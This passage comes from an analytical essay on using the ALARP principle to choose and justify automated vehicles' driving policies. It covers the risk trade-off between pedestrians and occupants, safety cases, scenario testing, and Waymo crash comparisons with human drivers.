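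This has some appeal, because the occupant benefits from the journey and the pedestrian does not. But it can put the occupant in much greater danger. Consider a harder swerve, option D, with a chance of death of 0.02 for the pedestrian and 0.23 for the occupant. Compared with B, it prevents 0.03 expected deaths outside the car and adds 0.08 inside. The ratio is about 2.7, so a factor of 3, which was meant to make companies spend generously on safety, would require the car to choose D, even though total expected deaths rise from 0.20 to 0.25.

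This approach also fits badly with section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects passengers as well as pedestrians. And it does not help if the car must endanger either a pedestrian or a motorcyclist, since both are outside the car.

A milder version would count the occupant's risk but give it less weight, because the occupant chose to travel. The car would minimise

pedestrian's risk + w × occupant's risk

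where w is a number below 1. With a weight of 0.5, A scores 0.305, B 0.125, C 0.18 and D 0.135, so the car takes B. Protecting only outsiders with a factor of 3 amounts to giving the occupant a weight of one third, which is low enough to make D the best option. Among these four options, any weight between 0.375 and 1 selects B.

Giving occupants' safety less weight is therefore a workable way to break the tie, but ALARP does not determine how much less. The justification that occupants chose the trip also does not apply to everyone. A child in the back seat did not choose it, and a patient may have no other way to reach a hospital. The software usually won't know who is inside, so it would have to treat all occupants as if they had chosen freely.

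### A default manoeuvre

Another way to break the loop is to fix a baseline. HSE wants duty-holders to compare all their options with the same one, normally the present situation. If that is not possible, HSE recommends using an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. For a car in an emergency, the baseline could be braking in its lane, which other drivers expect.

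HSE also allows duty-holders to relax a protection only in exceptional circumstances. In the offshore industry, using the test to justify removing a protection is known as "reverse ALARP", and *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), from the industry's trade body, OGUK, includes a section on avoiding it. A fixed baseline and a ban on going back would together stop the loop, but they would perversely always require the manufacturer to abandon the manoeuvre it started with. If A and B are the only options, a factor of 3 requires the car to move to B and stay there when the baseline is A, and to move to A when the baseline is B.

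A default makes more sense if the car leaves it only for a strong reason. Suppose the car must brake in its lane unless another manoeuvre reduces one person's risk by more than three times as much as it increases the other's. C meets this condition because it lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.14 and raises the occupant's by 0.03. B does not, because the reduction is only 1.79 times the increase. The car therefore takes C, which has the same total risk as B and leaves most of it with the pedestrian.

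If C were not available, the car would brake, and in a hundred such emergencies about 11 more people would die than if it had swerved. That is a lot of extra deaths to accept for the sake of predictability. The factor would also have the opposite effect from the one it had in Edwards, where it counted against the party that wanted to leave things as they were. Here it would protect the occupant, who is safer if the car stays in its lane.

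Some people would defend the default on the moral ground that doing harm is usually worse than allowing it. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a philosophy blog post, argues that some constraint against doing harm must apply to these cars, though it accepts that the exact form is unsettled. The constraint explains why the car should not accelerate into Keeling's motorcyclist. It gives much less support to braking in the street scene, because the car is already heading for the pedestrian under its own power. If it brakes and kills her, the manufacturer can't easily claim that it merely allowed her to die. The argument is stronger where a swerve would endanger a previously safe bystander on the pavement.

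### Designs that divide risk differently

The tie between B and C also occurs between designs for whole vehicles. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander argue that several designs can each reduce the overall risk as far as ALARP requires and still divide that risk differently. A manufacturer that chooses one of them is deciding who will bear the risk, whether or not it thinks of the choice that way.

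Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander, who work on safety-critical systems, give several reasons why this happens. One is that protecting against one danger can increase another. If engineers make a car's object detection more sensitive, it will miss fewer people but brake more often for objects that aren't there, which can cause a different collision. Another is that a measure may be worth its cost only when engineers count all the risks it reduces. Menon and Alexander also include cases in which engineers overlook a hazard or count the same risk twice. Those cases seem different, since a design that appears to be ALARP only because of a mistake may not be ALARP.

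Under Menon and Alexander's method, manufacturers state which risks they are giving priority to. Menon and Alexander describe ten such priorities, which they call risk profiles. Some aim to reduce a kind of accident, such as the most frequent collisions or the most severe ones. An "exposure" profile protects a chosen group, such as children. Two other profiles are based on fairness, and they lead to different conclusions about the example.

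"Fairness in outcome" aims at similar levels of risk by reducing the highest risk first. It favours B, where the highest risk is 0.15, over C, where it is 0.16. "Fairness in improvement" aims to make everyone safer by a similar amount, for instance compared with human driving. Suppose a human driver would have left the pedestrian with a 0.30 chance of dying and the occupant with 0.10. Fairness in improvement then favours C, because C lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.14 and the occupant's by 0.06, while B raises the occupant's by 0.05. A manufacturer could truthfully call either option fair.

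Menon and Alexander do not recommend one profile for every vehicle, and they deliberately allow for selfish motives. A developer might prioritize avoiding children because it fears the bad publicity of being the first to injure one. The manufacturer has to record its reasons in an assurance case, which applies the format of a safety case to ethical choices. It then turns those choices into engineering requirements, so "avoid harming children" could lead to a requirement for components that better distinguish children from adults. The manufacturer must also argue that its choice is compatible with the law and with social and ethical norms where the car will drive.

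In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) argue that anyone who introduces a system that transfers risk from some people to others must explicitly justify the transfer, even if the overall risk falls. They give the example of a vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid a crash. They compare this with compulsory vaccination, which reduces deaths overall but harms a small number of vulnerable people. They also note that nuclear guidance discusses how to balance risks within a system, while much of the guidance for other industries contains little about this.

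Menon and Alexander also argue that if a design favours passengers over pedestrians, the developer must make this clear to both. Such disclosure would be useful because a written policy is much easier to challenge. But it would help passengers more than pedestrians. A passenger who dislikes the policy can choose another taxi, while a pedestrian can avoid the cars only by staying off the streets where they drive.

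### Consent and fair exchange

Requiring everyone's actual consent would make road traffic impossible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, any resident could stop everyone else from driving in the town. A fixed threshold for acceptable risk is also hard to justify. The philosopher Robert Nozick noted that people who believe in rights think that stealing even a pin violates them. If even the smallest harm can violate someone's rights, it is unclear why a risk should have to reach a minimum probability to do so.

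Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. John Harsanyi assumed that they would have an equal chance of being anyone and would choose the arrangement with the best average. B and C then tie, because someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or the occupant faces a 0.10 chance of death under either. Rawls's concern for the worst-off favours B by one percentage point. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this exercise helps with real risks, since people already know a good deal about their own circumstances. For example, someone who rides every day and rarely walks has a reason to prefer C.

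The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. Society could not function if this right were absolute, so there must be exceptions. Hansson proposes that people may exchange risks. If one person may drive and endanger a neighbour, the neighbour may drive and endanger that person in return. Hansson extends this idea to society as a whole to cover people who take different kinds of risk. Exposing someone to a risk is then acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The system may also have to make up for inequalities caused by disease or disability.

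Hansson's account of the problem is better than ALARP's because it considers what the exposed person gets in return. A pedestrian who never rides in an automated car may still benefit from cheaper deliveries, or from a blind relative being able to travel alone. ALARP leaves these benefits out because, as Menon and Alexander point out, it does not consider benefits outside safety.

But the condition that the system must work to each person's advantage is fairly easy to meet. Suppose this pedestrian would face an emergency twice in 100,000 years with human drivers, each time with a 0.30 chance of death, and once in 100,000 years with automated cars. Her yearly risk of death would fall from 6 in a million to 1.6 in a million if the cars always chose C, and to 0.5 in a million if they always chose B.

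The choice then depends on what "equitable" means. C looks unfair to someone who only walks, because she faces four times the passenger's danger in an emergency while the passenger gets the benefit of the journey. It looks less unfair if she also rides often. The idea of fair exchange therefore supports B in a town where some people always walk and others always ride, but it does not determine how much the car should favour the walkers. Steigleder remarks in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

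### Responsibility for the danger

Kauppinen gives a more definite answer, which depends on who created the danger. In one of his examples, three students race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time. She can hit the students or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even though this would endanger one person instead of three. The students do not deserve to die, but they took the risk, and it would be unfair to make Sven bear the consequences.

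On this view, people become liable to bear a harm if they voluntarily do something that foreseeably creates a risk when they have a reasonable alternative. Kauppinen adapts the idea from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. McMahan imagines a conscientious driver who maintains a car well and drives carefully, but loses control through freak bad luck and heads towards a pedestrian. Although the driver is not to blame, McMahan thinks the danger should fall on the driver, who chose to take a heavy machine onto the road, rather than on the pedestrian.

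Kauppinen applies this reasoning to users of automated vehicles, arguing that designers should by default ensure that the user bears a greater chance of harm than an innocent outsider. This favours B over C. It does not necessarily favour D, because liability is a matter of degree and a careful driver's is low. If a pedestrian could save her life by diverting the driver's car so that the driver lost a leg, Kauppinen thinks she should do so even if it cost her a finger. An innocent person may therefore have to accept some of the harm. In terms of the weights above, the occupant's risk should count for less than the pedestrian's, but perhaps not much less. Even a weight of 0.9 is enough to choose B.

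One objection to putting the danger on the user is that the passenger in a driverless taxi does not choose its speed or its distance from parked vans. The manufacturer chooses both and profits from the journey, but it isn't in the car. Menon and Alexander similarly say that developers will be responsible for nearly all of the driving risk without being exposed to it. If liability depends on control, the passenger should bear a smaller share of it than McMahan's driver.

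Someone who takes an automated taxi instead of driving may also be making other people safer. It would be odd to hold this choice against them if the taxi is much less likely to hit anyone than they would have been. Kauppinen could reply that they might have walked or taken a train, but those options are not always available. He accepts that a driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital is fully excused if there is no other way to arrive in time. The same excuse should presumably apply to the patient if the car has no driver.

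But if the pedestrian is at fault because she ran into the road for fun, as the students did, the theory implies that more of the danger should fall on her, which might favour C or even A. Software often can't tell why she ran, as the Munich planner's designers concede. Kauppinen thinks people are better at such judgments, and sees this as a reason to restrict automated driving where vehicles often interact with people. He would weigh the lives saved by automation against the increase in unjust harm.

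This seems too favourable to human drivers. In Kauppinen's story, Ricky works out what is going on from the students' appearance and the time of year, but a real driver with half a second to react would probably just swerve or brake. The point about software is stronger. If a car can't tell who is at fault, programming it to treat the pedestrian as innocent is safer, since the opposite mistake would expose someone who did nothing wrong to more danger.

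A manufacturer is unlikely to choose B for these reasons alone. Its customers are mostly inside the car, and C reduces their chance of dying from 0.15 to 0.04. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) expresses doubt that firms would comply with an ethical restriction that reduced their profits, because they usually respond to what consumers want. If the public wants cars to choose B, a regulator will probably have to require it. The regulator could not enforce the rule by counting deaths, since B and C produce the same expected total.

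## Judging the driving policy before deployment

The comparison of braking with swerving assumed that each person's chance of death was known and did not specify who would do the calculations. In a real emergency, only the car's software can do them. It would be fast enough, since a planner that scores many paths ten times a second could easily calculate a few ratios as well. But an ALARP assessment is largely a search for better ways to reduce risk, and hardly any are left once the emergency has begun.

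### Why the car cannot make the assessment

A manufacturer that finds a risk too high can fit a better sensor, choose a quieter route or commission more tests. Half a second before an impact, none of these measures is available, and it is too late for the car to pass the parked van more slowly.

The car's estimates are also unreliable. *Policy ambition vs. capability* (2026), a study of Britain's readiness for automated vehicles, finds no method for measuring risk in real time and no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The car would have to estimate risk in moments, whereas HSE's warning that accident estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten was about figures that analysts had months to check.

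The software may even misidentify what is in front of it. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) says the most fundamental challenge in assuring such systems is that a machine makes decisions without a human's grasp of context. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen point out that a model trained on few examples of people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Even the most careful comparison of manoeuvres would then leave out the risk to that worker.

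They also describe a crash in San Francisco in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the victim underneath. Pulling over is often sensible after a collision, and a risk calculation that left out the pedestrian would probably have favoured it. Engineers could have prevented this by writing a rule in advance that a car must not move after hitting someone until it has located that person.

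Finally, nobody can review a calculation the car makes half a second before a crash until after the crash. By contrast, ORR can question the settings of Network Rail's speed tool between storms, and an inspector can reject a manufacturer's reasons for leaving out a sensor.

### The driving policy as the safety measure

The best reply is that the manufacturer can make the assessment before release, so the car doesn't need to. The manufacturer is the duty-holder, and the driving policy is one of its safety measures, like the brakes. Engineers can run several policies through the same large set of simulated scenarios, estimate how many people each would injure, and work out what each improvement would cost. In an emergency, the car only carries out the policy they chose, much as a train protection system applies the brakes under rules engineers set years earlier.

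Britain's nuclear industry already treats robots in this way. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) describes options studies, in which engineers compare alternatives and choose the best one to reduce risks as far as ALARP requires. They assess a robot for a particular task in a particular place, because a general analysis of its behaviour is not enough. This is evidence that the procedure can apply to an autonomous machine, but little evidence that it will be easy on the road, because a nuclear site is far more controlled than a street.

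A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much a company decides in advance. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night while its safety driver was reportedly looking at a phone. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists the technical causes, which included defects in the tracking software, an expectation that pedestrians would cross only at official crossings, and the disabling of the car's original emergency brake. Under ALARP, the company would have had to explain before the test why it could not keep that brake or replace it with something equivalent.

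### A speed past parked cars

Choosing a speed is the kind of decision that the test handles well. Suppose a manufacturer is deciding how fast its car should drive along a 100-metre row of parked cars, where the limit is 30 mph. All the figures for risk in this example are invented. Driving at 20 mph takes about 3.7 seconds longer, and if the passenger's time is worth £10 an hour, the delay costs about 1p. At £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 3, the manufacturer must choose 20 mph if

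deaths prevented per pass ≥ £0.0104 / (3 × £2,000,000) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹

or about 1.7 deaths per billion passes.

Engineers can relate a threshold that small to how often pedestrians step out, which they can observe. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car starts braking 0.3 seconds later at 7 metres per second squared. From 20 mph it stops with more than three metres to spare. From 30 mph it hits the pedestrian at about 18 mph. If one in 50 such collisions kills the pedestrian, slowing down meets the test as long as someone steps out at that distance more than once in about 12 million passes. Counting serious injuries as well, as the railway does, would make slowing down even easier to justify.

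The same method indicates where to stop. In the table, the benefit is the value of the deaths prevented.

| Change in speed | Extra time | Cost per pass | Deaths prevented per billion passes | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 25 mph | 1.5 seconds | 0.41p | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 25 to 20 mph | 2.2 seconds | 0.62p | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 to 15 mph | 3.7 seconds | 1.04p | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| 15 to 10 mph | 7.5 seconds | 2.07p | 0.2 | 52 |

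Each reduction in speed adds more travel time than the one before and prevents fewer deaths. With a factor of 3, the manufacturer must slow the car to 20 mph but may refuse to go lower, while a factor of 10 would require 15 mph. The result also depends on the size of the steps, as it did with Network Rail's tool. Comparing 15 mph directly with 30 mph gives a ratio of 1.9, so even a factor of 3 would require 15 mph. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a method and defend it.

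With four passengers, the delay costs four times as much, and the step-by-step test would require only 25 mph. Awkwardly, pedestrians would then get less protection from a full car than from a nearly empty one. A manufacturer could avoid this by using an average number of passengers, and the software would not have to count them.

The test works here because the main sacrifice is time. A slower car is safer for the pedestrian and usually for the passenger, so the manufacturer does not have to weigh one person's safety against the other's. If slow cars provoked dangerous overtaking, the manufacturer would have to subtract that risk from the safety gain, but it would probably be small by comparison.

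Slowing down does not prevent every emergency. If the pedestrian steps out only six metres ahead, the car travelling at 20 mph still hits them at about 13 mph unless it can steer away, so the policy has to cover that situation too.

### What the safety case records

A manufacturer would set out this reasoning in its safety case. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a report for the Department for Transport by the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, the University of York and two other partners, recommends that manufacturers of low-speed automated vehicles submit a summary of the safety case to the regulator. The company operating the vehicles would submit another summary for the places where they run. Manufacturers could show that the risk was acceptable by using ALARP, a positive risk balance or a comparison with a competent and careful driver.

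Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, using a notation that the University of York developed in the 1990s. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains the layout. The main claim is at the top, and the strategy for supporting it is below. The strategy leads to smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a reader can test each part separately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which follows British defence policy, puts "acceptably safe" at the top and defines it partly by whether the duty-holders can sign off the safety requirements. That typically involves showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP.

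For the parked cars, the main claim would be that the risk of hitting someone who steps out is as low as reasonably practicable. The supporting claims would be that the engineers considered a wide enough range of options, that their estimates are sound, and that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Simulations, track tests and records of near misses would supply the evidence.

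The manufacturer would document the options it rejected as thoroughly as the one it chose. It would record that it refused 15 mph because the cost was 8.6 times the benefit, explain why it used a factor of 3, and note that the decision would change if slowing to 15 mph prevented about three times as many deaths as estimated. It would also have to consider measures other than speed. For example, leaving more room beside the parked cars might protect pedestrians, but on a narrow street it could bring the car too close to oncoming cyclists.

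It also matters when the manufacturer writes the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international regulation requires a safety argument for type approval, and proposes that engineers develop it along with the design. Companies could once present the documents that standards required as their case for safety, but according to the paper this is no longer enough for automated driving. An argument written after the design is particularly weak evidence that a driving policy meets ALARP, because engineers who have already chosen a policy have little reason to look hard for a better one.

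The evidence should also include unavoidable crashes. HORIBA MIRA recommends that assessors consider more than whether a test ended in a collision. When another road user made the collision unavoidable, the car has still done well if it reduced the severity at least as much as a human driver probably would have. Under ALARP, assessors would also check whether one of the rejected policies would have done better in the same test at a reasonable cost.

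After release, the manufacturer must check its assumptions against what happens on the road. Suppose it finds that people step out near schools four times as often as it had assumed. The ratio for slowing from 20 to 15 mph would fall from 8.6 to about 2.2, and the manufacturer would have to slow its vehicles to 15 mph there. Reed Mobility, a consultancy, asked for this kind of monitoring in its response to the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission. It wanted companies to record near misses and traffic offences as well as crashes, and to have procedures for recalls and updates.

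The safety case also protects the manufacturer, because a dated record of options and estimates is the best evidence of what the manufacturer could have known when it made the decision. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* suggests that the Automated Vehicles Act's comparison with human drivers may let designers argue for well-founded trade-offs, though it called firm conclusions premature without detailed regulations.

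### Too strict and too lax

Some safety engineers think that a comparison with human drivers is not enough. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car-parts maker Bosch, considers a car that is too likely to misclassify motorway construction workers and hit them. The fault would hardly affect the fleet's accident rate, because most kilometres of motorway have no such workers, but Burton doubts that courts or the public would tolerate it.

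ALARP explains why they would be right. Suppose the fault would kill one worker over five years and retraining the software would cost £1 million. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the cost is half the benefit, so even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the retraining. A positive risk balance would not require it if the fleet were already safer than human drivers. Burton argues more generally that matching the average driver may not be a sufficient defence if good engineering practice would make a car much safer.

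Koopman and Widen are less confident about ALARP. They compare it with the car industry's usual standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, and suggest that ALARP might be "too rigorous and too lax" for novel or immature technology. It may be too strict because a manufacturer must reduce even a reasonable risk further if that is practicable. It may be too lax because there may be no practicable way to reduce a new technology's risk to a level that the people affected would accept.

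The second half of the objection, that a company could show it had taken every reasonable measure and still have a dangerous car, is more serious. HSE's upper limit on individual risk does little to prevent this. If everyone in Britain faced the 1 in 10,000 yearly risk it allows, about 6,700 people would die each year, nearly four times as many as died on the roads in 2019. The standard of a careful and competent driver is a much better minimum.

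The complaint that ALARP is too strict has some merit if extra requirements delay a car that would save lives. A company assessing a single measure might not count the people whom human drivers would kill during the delay. But manufacturers can add many measures through software updates after release, and a rule that costs a passenger a penny is unlikely to delay a launch. For a measure that would take years to develop, the regulator could authorise the car and set a date for adding the measure.

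In their work on net risk, Koopman and Widen still recommend applying either ALARP or the absence of unreasonable risk to each kind of behaviour separately. They observe that under both standards regulators mostly ask whether a company should have reduced a specific risk further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm. A car with the construction-worker fault would fail that examination even if its average record were excellent.

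### Scenarios that nobody tested

Engineers can compare policies only on the scenarios they think to include. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to find the dangerous ones and describes the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. A crash often requires several conditions to coincide. For example, glare may briefly hide the vehicle ahead from a camera. This usually does no harm because the tracking software fills the gap, but it becomes dangerous if the software fails to do so while the car is following closely.

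HORIBA MIRA's report gives an example in which 20 features, such as lane width and a cyclist's speed, describe a scenario, and each can take ten values. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer simulating a million of them every second would need about three million years to run them all. Engineers can choose samples cleverly, but HORIBA MIRA warns against assuming that they can discard all but one in a billion combinations without missing anything important.

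One partial remedy, recommended by HORIBA MIRA, is to approve a vehicle only for specific routes or areas and do much of the testing there. A car tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not then operate in Milton Keynes. Another partial remedy is to count errors that cause no harm. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, testers should still record a failure. If only one undetected pedestrian in 1,000 steps into the road, this method would reveal the fault about 1,000 times sooner than waiting for a collision.

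Neither remedy deals fully with what Koopman and Widen call a heavy tail, a large number of hazards that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and each occurs once in a billion kilometres. A car will meet one every 100,000 km on average. A test of 10 million km will reveal only about 100 of them, and fixing those will remove 1% of the danger.

A manufacturer could in principle use ALARP to decide when to stop searching for hazards. With a disproportion factor of 3 and a value of £2 million per death prevented, it must spend another £1 million on testing if that would prevent at least one sixth of an expected death. But to apply this rule, the manufacturer has to estimate the danger from hazards it has not found. The rate at which tests reveal new hazards gives some guidance, but not a reliable estimate.

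Tests that count only collisions will miss other harm too. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain may rarely hit anyone, but it can block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A manufacturer comparing driving policies would need to count the risk to people waiting for the fire engine.

### Policies learned from data

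The parked-cars example assumed that engineers could tell the car to drive at 20 mph. They can do this easily with a written rule, and they can identify a bad rule just as easily. Tesla once programmed its driver-assistance software to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and removed the feature in a recall. If a neural network had learned to do the same by imitating human drivers, engineers would have had no 5.6 mph threshold to delete.

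A manufacturer can still apply ALARP to a trained model, but it has to compare whole models instead of individual rules. The options might be more training examples of parked cars, a different training method, or a separate program that limits the speed whatever the model outputs. The limiter is the easiest to justify in a safety case because an assessor can check it directly. It would not help with a subtler fault, such as recognising pedestrians less reliably at dusk.

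For machine-learning components, HORIBA MIRA recommends that companies set measurable requirements, such as how often the system must detect a pedestrian, and audit both the training data and the test data. They should then test the component again inside the complete vehicle, in case the combination behaves unexpectedly. These checks can show that a model meets a requirement, but not which of its behaviours a small change in training would improve. Because retraining can change other behaviours too, the manufacturer has to repeat much of the comparison each time. That makes each further reduction in risk more expensive, so a company could reject a measure as grossly disproportionate largely because it chose a design that is hard to correct. An inspector should ask whether a more easily corrected design was practicable.

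### When policies differ only in who is endangered

Testing in advance gives the manufacturer better figures for an emergency, but it does not change how ALARP can use them. Even if a million simulations showed that one policy divides the danger like option B in the earlier example and another like option C, the two policies would still tie under ALARP.

Koopman and Widen propose a simple rule that a manufacturer could adopt until people agree on a better one. Once the car is reasonably likely to harm someone, it may try to reduce that harm but may not do so by harming anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several people inside the car. They accept that the rule will sometimes fail to minimise harm, but defend it as easy to define and consistent with the German ethics commission's guidelines.

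The rule protects bystanders well, but its effect depends on where the car is already heading. When the car is heading for a tree, the rule protects the pedestrian. In the opening example, the car is heading for the pedestrian, and swerving into the barrier would put the passenger in new danger. The rule would apparently keep the car in its lane, which favours the passenger. Nothing in ALARP supports that choice over swerving.

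In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen suggest, more broadly, defining safety as satisfying a set of constraints instead of reducing total risk as far as possible. For example, a constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule out a system that halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) adopt the same view and extend it to all complex systems.

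ALARP is one constraint among several in this scheme. A manufacturer would first discard policies that endangered pedestrians, passengers or any other group too much, then look for reasonably practicable improvements among the rest. Somebody must still set the limit on risk for each group, and two policies that satisfy the constraints may differ in whom they endanger.

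## Checking which road users carry the remaining risk

Once automated vehicles are in service, casualty records begin to show whom they hurt. The usual test of those records is a positive risk balance, the requirement that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. The German ethics commission made this a condition of licensing in 2017, and Koopman and Widen report that Germany's car industry has since used it as its guide to acceptable safety. If O, P and C are the yearly deaths among vehicle occupants, pedestrians and cyclists, a fleet passes when

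(O + P + C) with automated vehicles < (O + P + C) with human drivers

One of the three figures can rise as long as the others fall by more. In this invented example, a country with 150 road deaths a year could replace its human drivers with any of three driving policies, and the amount of travel stays the same.

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
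| Vehicle occupants | 100 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 36 | 34 | 20 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 104 | 101 |

All three policies pass, and X has the lowest total. But X kills 40% more cyclists than human drivers do, perhaps because its cars keep away from oncoming traffic by driving closer to the kerb. HSE's upper limit on individual risk would not rule this out. If the country has a million regular cyclists, their yearly risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 71,000, still far below the limit of 1 in 10,000.

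### Why the average is not enough

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission treated fairness as part of what makes a risk tolerable, because some of the benefits of automated vehicles go only to their users. Under policy X, a cyclist who never uses a car is in more danger than before, and has little reason to accept that danger in exchange for saving the lives of 50 occupants each year.

However, choosing Y over X for the sake of fairness would save four cyclists and two pedestrians a year but lead to ten more occupant deaths. If X were the only policy ready for use, refusing it would result in 50 more deaths a year. A regulator might then do better to authorise X and set a deadline for correcting the danger to cyclists.

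Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but add five conditions. A manufacturer should limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, avoid driving that would be negligent in a human, follow the industry's own safety standards, satisfy regulators about each specific kind of risk, and address ethical and equity concerns. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The second fleet would pass a check on risk to groups, because pedestrians as a group are much safer, but it would fail the condition about negligence.

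The average can also hide poor driving software. Suppose new automated cars have 10% fewer fatal crashes than the existing fleet, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The software could still drive worse than a person in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had about 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although the cars were still much safer than the average American vehicle.

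### Waymo's results

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company that publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark is the crash rate of human-driven passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

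The table counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, however slightly and whoever was at fault. The 95% ranges come from applying a standard formula for rare events to Waymo's counts, with the human benchmark taken as exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
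| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Rear-end, between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

These figures show no sign that Waymo protects its passengers by shifting risk onto vulnerable road users. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 20% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and about 13% of Waymo's. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reductions for these three groups would still be about 89%, 80% and 73%. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, also found statistically significant reductions for all three.

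Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably runs into the Waymo, so a large share of the remaining risk falls on Waymo's passengers and on people in the cars behind.

Serious injuries are too rare to break down by type of road user. Waymo counts about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. It doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in death rates.

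### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. For Waymo, they used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. The human data came from police records, but companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each Waymo report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about.

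Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (rate ratio 0.32, 95% range 0.25 to 0.40). The results for vulnerable road users were much less certain.

| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| A cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| A motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. Its range runs from a fall of more than 60% to nearly a fourfold rise, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's 86% reduction.

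The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's human benchmark is about 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is about 0.05 police-reported cyclist crashes. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the busy districts its cars serve and the IIHS benchmark covers whole urban areas, including quiet suburbs. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had nine, which is only a third fewer and could be due to chance. The reduction for pedestrians would shrink to about 70%, which is still too large to explain easily by chance. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for its streets, but the evidence about cyclists depends heavily on it.

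### What the crash totals leave out

Passengers' risk is the hardest to measure. Driverless cars often travel empty between trips, and 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed involved an empty car. Nobody publishes how many miles Waymo's cars drive with a passenger aboard, so people outside the company can't calculate a passenger's risk per mile. Waymo also classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, which doesn't show who suffered it.

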